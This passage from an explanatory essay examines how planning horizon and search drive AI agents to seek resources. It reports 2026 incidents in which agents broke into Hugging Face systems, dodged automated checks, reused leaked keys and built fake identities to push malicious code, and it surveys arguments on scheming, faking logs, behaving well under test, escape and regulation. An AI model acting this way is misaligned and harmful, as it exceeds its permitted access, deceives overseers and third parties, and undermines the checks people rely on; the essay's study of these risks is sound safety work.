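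The agents' efforts to avoid detection were also "fairly myopic", as METR puts it, because the agents mostly dodged automated checks that blocked their next move. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people, although METR warns that its scans could have missed more sophisticated concealment. An agent that wanted to keep its access for months would have had good reason to worry about people noticing.

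### Fake identities in a British test

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs.

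In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the agents' actions caused real-world harm, but the agents gained accounts. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

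A fake identity achieves nothing by itself, so this was a multi-step plan. AISI still concludes that the agent acted to complete its assigned task. The agent did not try to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's own systems, as an agent seeking access for its own sake might have done. The task was difficult, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and not a fictional scenario.

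### Why a task-length goal is enough

In all three incidents, agents sought access to further a goal that apparently ended with the evaluation, or at most with the evaluations of their peers. As in the worked example, the important factor is how soon a resource becomes useful, and a task that runs for days leaves time for many resources to become useful before it ends. Proposals to restrict long-term planning agents would therefore miss this behaviour if they covered only agents whose goals extend beyond their current task.

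Impossible tasks make acquisition even more attractive, because ordinary work on them earns nothing. Suppose gaining forbidden access takes 50 steps and then gives the agent a 1% chance of passing, for a reward of 1. At a discount factor of γ, the attempt is worth 0.01γ⁵⁰, which is positive for any γ above 0, so discounting alone never makes ordinary work the better choice.

A penalty for leaving the permitted environment can deter the attempt. At γ = 0.9, the attempt is worth about 0.00005, so an immediate penalty of 0.0001 is enough. At γ = 0.99, it is worth about 0.006, so the penalty has to be more than sixty times larger. A hard cutoff before step 50 would remove the incentive without any penalty.

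The Hugging Face data fit this reasoning. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had not been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often, on average, as a solved one.

The agents may not have weighed future benefits at all. OpenAI reviewed how the models involved were trained and found that training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating and probing their environment. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a hidden program got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common as training went on. An agent with this habit may start probing whenever it gets stuck, even if it has no clear idea how that will help. METR reports that agents often lacked a clear account of how attacking Hugging Face would serve their objective. Telling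 such an agent to consider only the near future might do little to stop the probing, because the habit is already part of its policy.

Access can also outlast the agent that acquired it. On July 19, agents running a different internal OpenAI model found keys and code left from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software repository. Like the reused accounts in the AISI test, this incident shows how successive agents, each working only on its own task, can accumulate resources that none of them planned to keep.

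The behaviour is still serious. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot".

### Why the incidents cannot separate horizon from search

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had long runs, large reasoning budgets and hundreds of collaborators. OpenAI varied agents' reasoning budgets and found that those with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. This is some evidence that search effort matters, but a larger budget also lets an agent take more actions, which gives it more chances to come across the board.

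Running agents in parallel adds another kind of search. If 1,200 agents search independently for a working password and each has a 0.1% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%. Only about one agent can be expected to find the password, but if the agents share what they find, one success gives it to all of them. Something similar happened in the attack. A single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them. The next day, after an agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

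The model also matters. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't tell which model was more prone to attack without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. Instructions seem to matter too. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production system prompt and supporting software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

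Incidents are also a biased sample, because someone has to notice them. AISI's investigation began when its security team spotted unusual data transfers, and OpenAI's began with a security alert on July 19. OpenAI had missed or underestimated earlier signs. Its agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and in June staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run but decided they didn't need to stop it. METR's transcripts cover agents involved in the incident, so they can't show how the tens of thousands of others behaved. AISI reviewed all 122 runs, which gives a proper rate, but only for one challenge under unusual conditions. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents reused what earlier ones had left.

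This bias probably hides long-horizon behaviour more than short-horizon behaviour. An agent that wants a result today may set off alarms, while one that wants to keep its access for a year has reason to move slowly and quietly. The lack of long-horizon agents in these accounts is therefore only weak evidence that they don't exist.

The evidence about motive also has problems. METR had over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to do most of the reading. METR did not have time to check the motive counts in detail, and it found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing. The reasoning in a transcript also may not have driven the agent's choice. In the four-in-a-row traces, the deeper moves often did not drive the choice.

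Seeing what an agent does with its access after it has passed would be more informative. An agent that cares only about the task has no further use for stolen credentials, while one with a longer horizon has reason to keep them. But many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably before submitting their answers.

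## Arguments over relying on short horizons

In the 2026 incidents, the agents apparently had no goals beyond finishing their own tasks or their peers', but those tasks ran long enough to make stolen access useful. A designer might shorten the horizon further, but this helps only if short-horizon agents do enough useful work for developers to choose them, and if their horizons stay short.

### What short-horizon agents could do

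The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that most of AI's power will come from systems with short-term goals. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the product on its own merits, as with a program, a bridge design or a choice of stocks for next week. Maximizing a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. An agent that is short-term in this sense need not be myopic, since designing a bridge takes many steps, and in the worked example 20 steps were enough to make acquisition worthwhile.

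Barak and Edelman accept that someone may build a capable AI with long-term goals, but they doubt that it would beat people helped by short-term AI. They imagine two competing companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. To take control of society, an AI would have to outperform the first kind of company, which is much harder than outperforming unaided humans.

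Proponents of relying on short horizons mainly argue that skill at prediction gives less of an advantage as the horizon grows. A sophisticated model forecasts tomorrow's weather far better than a rule of thumb does, but does little better for a day several months away. If business and politics are similarly unpredictable, even a superhuman planner would gain little from an elaborate ten-year plan.

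They also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. The jobs with the longest horizons therefore didn't go to the highest scorers. This is weak evidence, because companies don't always hire the best candidate and the tests cover only some of the abilities an executive needs. In the same data, chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees averaged about 0.4, so the larger companies did have higher-scoring leaders.

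Agents may also be hard to train on long-horizon tasks. Suppose an agent gets its reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. It finishes a 10-step task 60% of the time and a 100-step task 0.6% of the time, so on the longer task it has about a hundredth as many successes per attempt to learn from.

AI systems have since become able to do much longer tasks. METR (2026) reports that its time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, rose about sixfold in nine months. At that rate, it would go from one working day to a working year of 250 days in about 28 months. But METR warns that the time horizon measures how much human labour a task takes, not how long an AI can work independently. A year-long programming project could also be short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense if people can test the finished program. In *All of boazbarak's Comments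 + Replies*, Barak treats it as an open question how performance changes as the horizon grows. He thinks that, for a long time, the most economical training horizon could remain far shorter than a takeover would require.

When the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong, some commenters objected that long-term planning can be useful even in an unpredictable world. Wealth and technology can grow for decades, so a planner can benefit from accumulating them without predicting any particular event. If two companies start at the same size and one grows by 5% a year and the other by 3%, the first is 78% larger after 30 years. Barak replied that simple rules capture most of what is predictable in the long run, so a more complex planner can add little. That may limit how much a long-horizon agent can outperform people, but the agent would still have a reason to seek resources, because acquiring them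 is itself a simple rule.

Long-term planning could also spread without being a decisive advantage. If it improved a system only as much as 50% more computing power would, many companies would probably still want it.

### Safety research with short-term AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that much of the work needed to make AI safe doesn't require AI with long-term goals. An AI can look for bugs, run short experiments, test a system's security or draft a paper, and people can check the results fairly quickly.

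His more ambitious example is a person who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI suggests each next step and optimizes only for the reward she gives that suggestion. If she can recognise good steps, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that really lead to a billion dollars. The plan covers a year, but the AI's reward for each suggestion doesn't depend on how the year turns out, so it has no reason to gather power to protect the plan.

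This arrangement resembles MONA with a human overseer, and it depends on how well the person judges the suggestions. With heavy search, the AI could well find a suggestion that looks excellent but would do harm. Carlsmith notes that such an AI would produce plans that merely look good, rather than plans for an AI takeover. That failure is less alarming, but it could still do serious damage.

He also gives several reasons for pessimism:

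- People may be unable to check the most important safety work.
- Developers may not have enough control over an AI's goals to keep them short-term.
- Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one.
- Systems with long-term goals may simply be more competitive.

A short horizon can also stop an AI from caring about things people want it to care about. Developers want a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. Carlsmith suggests that human overseers could rely on their own reasoning about the long-term effects of an AI's proposals, but they would then have more to get right.

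### How far ahead a power-seeking agent must look

In a later essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith lists conditions an AI must meet before it seeks power in the way people fear. It must care about outcomes far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computers but have no time to hack into them. Search matters too, because the agent must consider a power-seeking plan. It must also prefer that plan overall, given the chance of failure, any reluctance about the steps involved and how satisfied it would be with ordinary work.

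The horizon an agent needs therefore depends on how fast it can acquire resources. In the worked example, cutting the acquisition time from 3 steps to 1 would lower the threshold from 6 steps to 2, so a time limit that is safe for one agent may be too long for another that acquires resources faster.

Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking, and he sees no strong commercial case for AI that optimizes over unlimited time. But companies will probably want help with some longer tasks, such as growing a business over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. Smaller-scale power-seeking also takes much less time, as the 2026 incidents showed.

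### Agents that benefit from their predecessors

A series of short-horizon agents may behave like one agent with a long horizon. For example, an operator might run a new copy of a trading agent every day, with each copy caring only about that day's profit. Each copy would earn more if the previous one had set up a profitable trade for it, so the copies might come to cooperate even though none of them cares about the next day's profit.

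An agent that doesn't value the future at all may still give up a present reward, as a long-horizon agent might. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Hubinger and Xu, 2021) gives the example of a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 now and reduces its successor's reward by 10. A myopic agent should press it. But if every agent presses, each gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of -9, whereas each gets 0 if no agent presses. If the agents reason alike and know that they do, each can take its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose. It then expects to be 9 better off if it doesn't press, so it gives up the immediate reward.

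Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect. Suppose instead that pressing the button takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on will not press the button if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that step 1,000 has passed. Similarly, an agent that can't tell training from deployment may behave deceptively if it expects the possible gain in deployment to outweigh the loss in training.

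The best answer is that the agents can't enforce such a bargain. By the time an agent acts, its predecessor has already finished, so refraining can't change what the agent inherits. An agent that considers only the effects its actions cause will press the button. Hubinger and Xu suggest deliberately building agents like this, with what they call a "dumb decision theory". But such agents do worse in these situations than agents that cooperate, so they may have a reason to change how they make decisions.

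Whether an agent learns to favor immediate reward also depends on the training method. *Scheming AIs* describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent can either take a reward of 1 each day or give 10 to the next day's agent. Under a basic policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded actions more likely, agents learned to take the 1. Under Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, some agents learned to give away the 10 almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm did not count rewards from later days. An agent that usually cooperates will usually have received 10 from the day before, and the algorithm can mistakenly attribute this reward to the present day's cooperation.

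Common training methods for language models, such as PPO and GRPO, are policy-gradient methods, which is somewhat reassuring. A later comment under *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that current training teaches reward-seeking agents not to cooperate in this way, if developers include suitable situations in it.

Agents can also benefit from their predecessors without striking a bargain with them. In 2026, some found accounts and keys that earlier agents had left behind. Operators can reduce this risk by deleting accounts, keys and files after every run.

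Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, has proposed a stricter separation. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, he describes an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and cares only about reward in the current episode. When the person presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, so effects outside the room can't earn the agent any reward it cares about. Cohen acknowledges that this would be inconvenient for some uses, because the agent couldn't interact with the economy at high frequency.

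### Imitating people who plan ahead

Language models first learn to predict the next token, which is about as short-term as a training objective can be. But the people who wrote the training text had plans, and a model that accurately predicts what someone saving for retirement would write will produce a plan that covers decades.

Barak and Edelman argue that training a model to predict human text one token at a time doesn't give it its own reason to plan. If a model wanted to make its future text easier to predict, it could write "blah" over and over. The first few repetitions would be unlikely, but after about ten, the next would be easy to predict. GPT-3 didn't do this because its training rewarded accurate prediction of human text.

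An imitator can also make mistakes about what people want, and a short horizon doesn't correct them. In an example from Hubinger and Xu, an agent sees a person buying paperclips, concludes that people tend to acquire paperclips, and turns the universe into paperclips.

Cohen is more optimistic about accurate imitation, because an imitator's behaviour becomes more like a person's as it improves. Predicting exactly what someone would write might require superhuman abilities, but the result would be only about as effective as what that person would have written. Even a group of such models supervising one another would resemble a human organisation. This may be the best answer to the worry about imitation, because the model's long-term plans would be no more dangerous than those people already make.

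The protection weakens once developers optimize the imitator for something else. Cohen regards current chatbots as hybrids because they learn first from human text and then through reinforcement learning. He thinks this retraining could plausibly unlock abilities that imitation had left unused. Heavy search can also take an imitator beyond ordinary human behaviour by making it likely to choose a plan that people rarely propose. If a short-horizon scorer ranks the plans, the search would favour acquiring unneeded access only if that access pays off quickly.

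### Goals that outlast training

Training on short tasks can also produce an agent with a long-term goal. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers train an AI to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The AI could learn to want as many coins as possible in those ten minutes, or over all time. If both goals produce the same behaviour during training, both earn the same reward. Similarly, evolution never selected people for what their actions would do in a trillion years, but some people care about that anyway.

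Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is any natural unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the period over which training directly penalises an agent for ignoring consequences. This period is close to the optimization horizon, but the trained agent may care about consequences beyond either one.

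Developers can also misjudge how long the incentivized episode is. Training a language model to predict each token also pushes it to process early tokens in ways that help it predict later ones. Developers who treat each predicted token as a separate episode might miss this and conclude that training never pushes the model to think further ahead.

Selection between agents can lengthen the incentivized episode too. Suppose developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the agent that does best in the final game. This favors agents that sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last, even if the main training algorithm treats each game separately. Carlsmith thinks such selection may be much weaker than the pressure from the main algorithm, depending on the details.

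According to one reply to Barak and Edelman, attempts to correct short-term misbehaviour could also favour long-term goals. Developers often learn more about a program by running it than by reading its code, so they have reason to reward good results, but doing so also rewards agents that fake logs or hide complaints. If developers later discover the tampering and train against it, an agent may learn to be honest, or it may learn to tamper only when nobody will find out later.

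For example, suppose 95 out of 100 candidate agents tamper whenever they can avoid detection for a day. The other 5 have long-term goals and tamper only if they expect never to be caught. If an audit a month later removes 90% of the first group, the agents with long-term goals go from 5% of the total to 34%. After a second audit, they make up 84%. Honest agents would survive the audits too, so the danger depends partly on how many of the initial candidates are honest.

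Companies have reason to prevent agents from tampering with records, because a business that relies on false records suffers some of the harm itself, as it does when an employee commits fraud. It may therefore look for the underlying cause of the tampering rather than only train away the signs. This incentive is weaker if other people suffer most of the harm or if the agent hides its tampering well.

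An agent with a long-term goal might also cooperate with training to protect that goal, since training is less likely to change an agent that performs well. Many long-term goals could lead to this behaviour. Hubinger and Xu hope that myopia would prevent it, because cooperating means giving up something now for a later benefit. But they stress that training an agent on short-term rewards doesn't guarantee that it will think only in the short term.

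Barak and Edelman make the strongest counterargument, which is that a long-term goal will emerge consistently from short-term training only if it is correlated with, or causally related to, the training objective. For example, an AI that learned to write software through separate tasks might later have to write the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accepting a low reward for it in order to score highly on future tasks. Barak and Edelman don't expect this, because training rewarded each task separately. MONA's test-writing experiment supports them, since the agent learned to write trivial tests only when training passed the later reward back to the test-writing step.

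However, that experiment can't rule out a goal that makes no difference during training. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that short-term training could accidentally produce an AI with long-term goals, though they think avoiding this would be easier than giving an explicitly long-term AI the right goals.

Developers could try to make goals that extend beyond the episode lower the AI's reward during training. In the gold-coin task, they could offer the AI a machine that takes five minutes to build but produces coins only after the ten-minute episode ends. An AI that wants coins over all time would build the machine and collect fewer coins during the episode, so training would discourage that goal. But if the AI realised that the machine was part of its training, it might choose not to build it and so keep the goal.

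### What the law should restrict

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distrust tests for a similar reason and propose restricting the horizon by law. They define long-term planning agents as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. They would ban building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

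Advocates of short horizons worry that an agent that maximizes long-term reward will try to remove people who might withhold it. In an interview, Cohen describes an agent that takes control of its own reward, sets it to the maximum and then tries to prevent any interruption. Suppose such an agent receives a reward of 1 per step and has a 1% chance of interruption after each step. Reducing that chance to 0.1% increases expected total reward by only about 0.09 for an agent with a 5-step horizon, but by 900 for an agent with an unlimited horizon and no discounting. An agent can benefit from tampering at any horizon, but a long horizon gives it a much stronger reason to prevent interruption afterwards.

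*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, emphasises a dilemma in testing whether an agent would escape human control. Testers may have to give the agent a real opportunity to escape. They could offer a fake one instead, but an agent that saw through the deception could behave well in order to pass. Cohen adds that years of successful tests on agents that don't recognise they are being tested would provide no evidence about agents that do.

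An agent that cares only about the present step normally has no reason to behave well in a test to gain freedom later, because the benefit would come after that step. Tests of such an agent should therefore be more informative about its motives than tests of a long-horizon agent, though a small test could still miss a rare exploit.

Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be safe and very beneficial, and he wants to relax the proposed ban once researchers know how to identify the safe ones. Until then, the ban would also stop some useful systems, and regulators would need a way to estimate which agents are "sufficiently capable".

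The definition covers algorithms designed for long-term planning, so it might not cover a system that acquired a long-term goal by accident. It also doesn't specify how long a "long time horizon" is, and the tasks in the 2026 incidents lasted only hours or days.

Osogami (2025), in the position paper *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, proposes regulating how far agents operate on their own. Many existing rules use computational scale to estimate how dangerous an AI system could be. Osogami argues that this is inadequate for agents whose abilities come mainly from computation they do while running. Most of the search discussed here is computation of this kind.

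Neither proposal specifically covers the four combinations of horizon and search, but the table shows how each would probably treat the two mixed agents.

| Agent | Ban on capable long-term planners | Rules based on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, heavy search, with human approval of every action | Allowed | Few restrictions |
| Short horizon, heavy search, running alone for days | Allowed | Restricted |
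| Long horizon, light search, with human approval of every action | Banned if sufficiently capable | Few restrictions |
| Long horizon, light search, running alone for days | Banned if sufficiently capable | Restricted |

The ban would not limit how much a short-horizon agent searches, unless the controls on resources happened to limit the agent's computing power. Like MONA, the ban would do little to prevent single-step reward hacking.

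A rule based on autonomy would limit total search only if the agent also searched lightly at each decision. In the worked example, an agent that searched heavily had a 63% chance of finding the exploit at a single decision, so even frequent reviews could come too late. Frequent reviews could still interrupt a slow acquisition before the resource becomes useful.

A ban based on planning horizon and a rule based on autonomy could treat Carlsmith's billion-dollar adviser differently. The person it advises pursues a goal a year away, but the AI optimizes only for the reward she gives its next suggestion, so the ban might not apply. The autonomy rule would place few restrictions on the AI as long as she reviewed every suggestion, and more if she let it carry out the whole plan alone.

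Autonomy would probably be easier to regulate than planning horizon. An inspector can use records to count the actions an agent took without human approval, but can't directly measure the planning horizon of a trained language model. No jurisdiction appears to have adopted either proposal.
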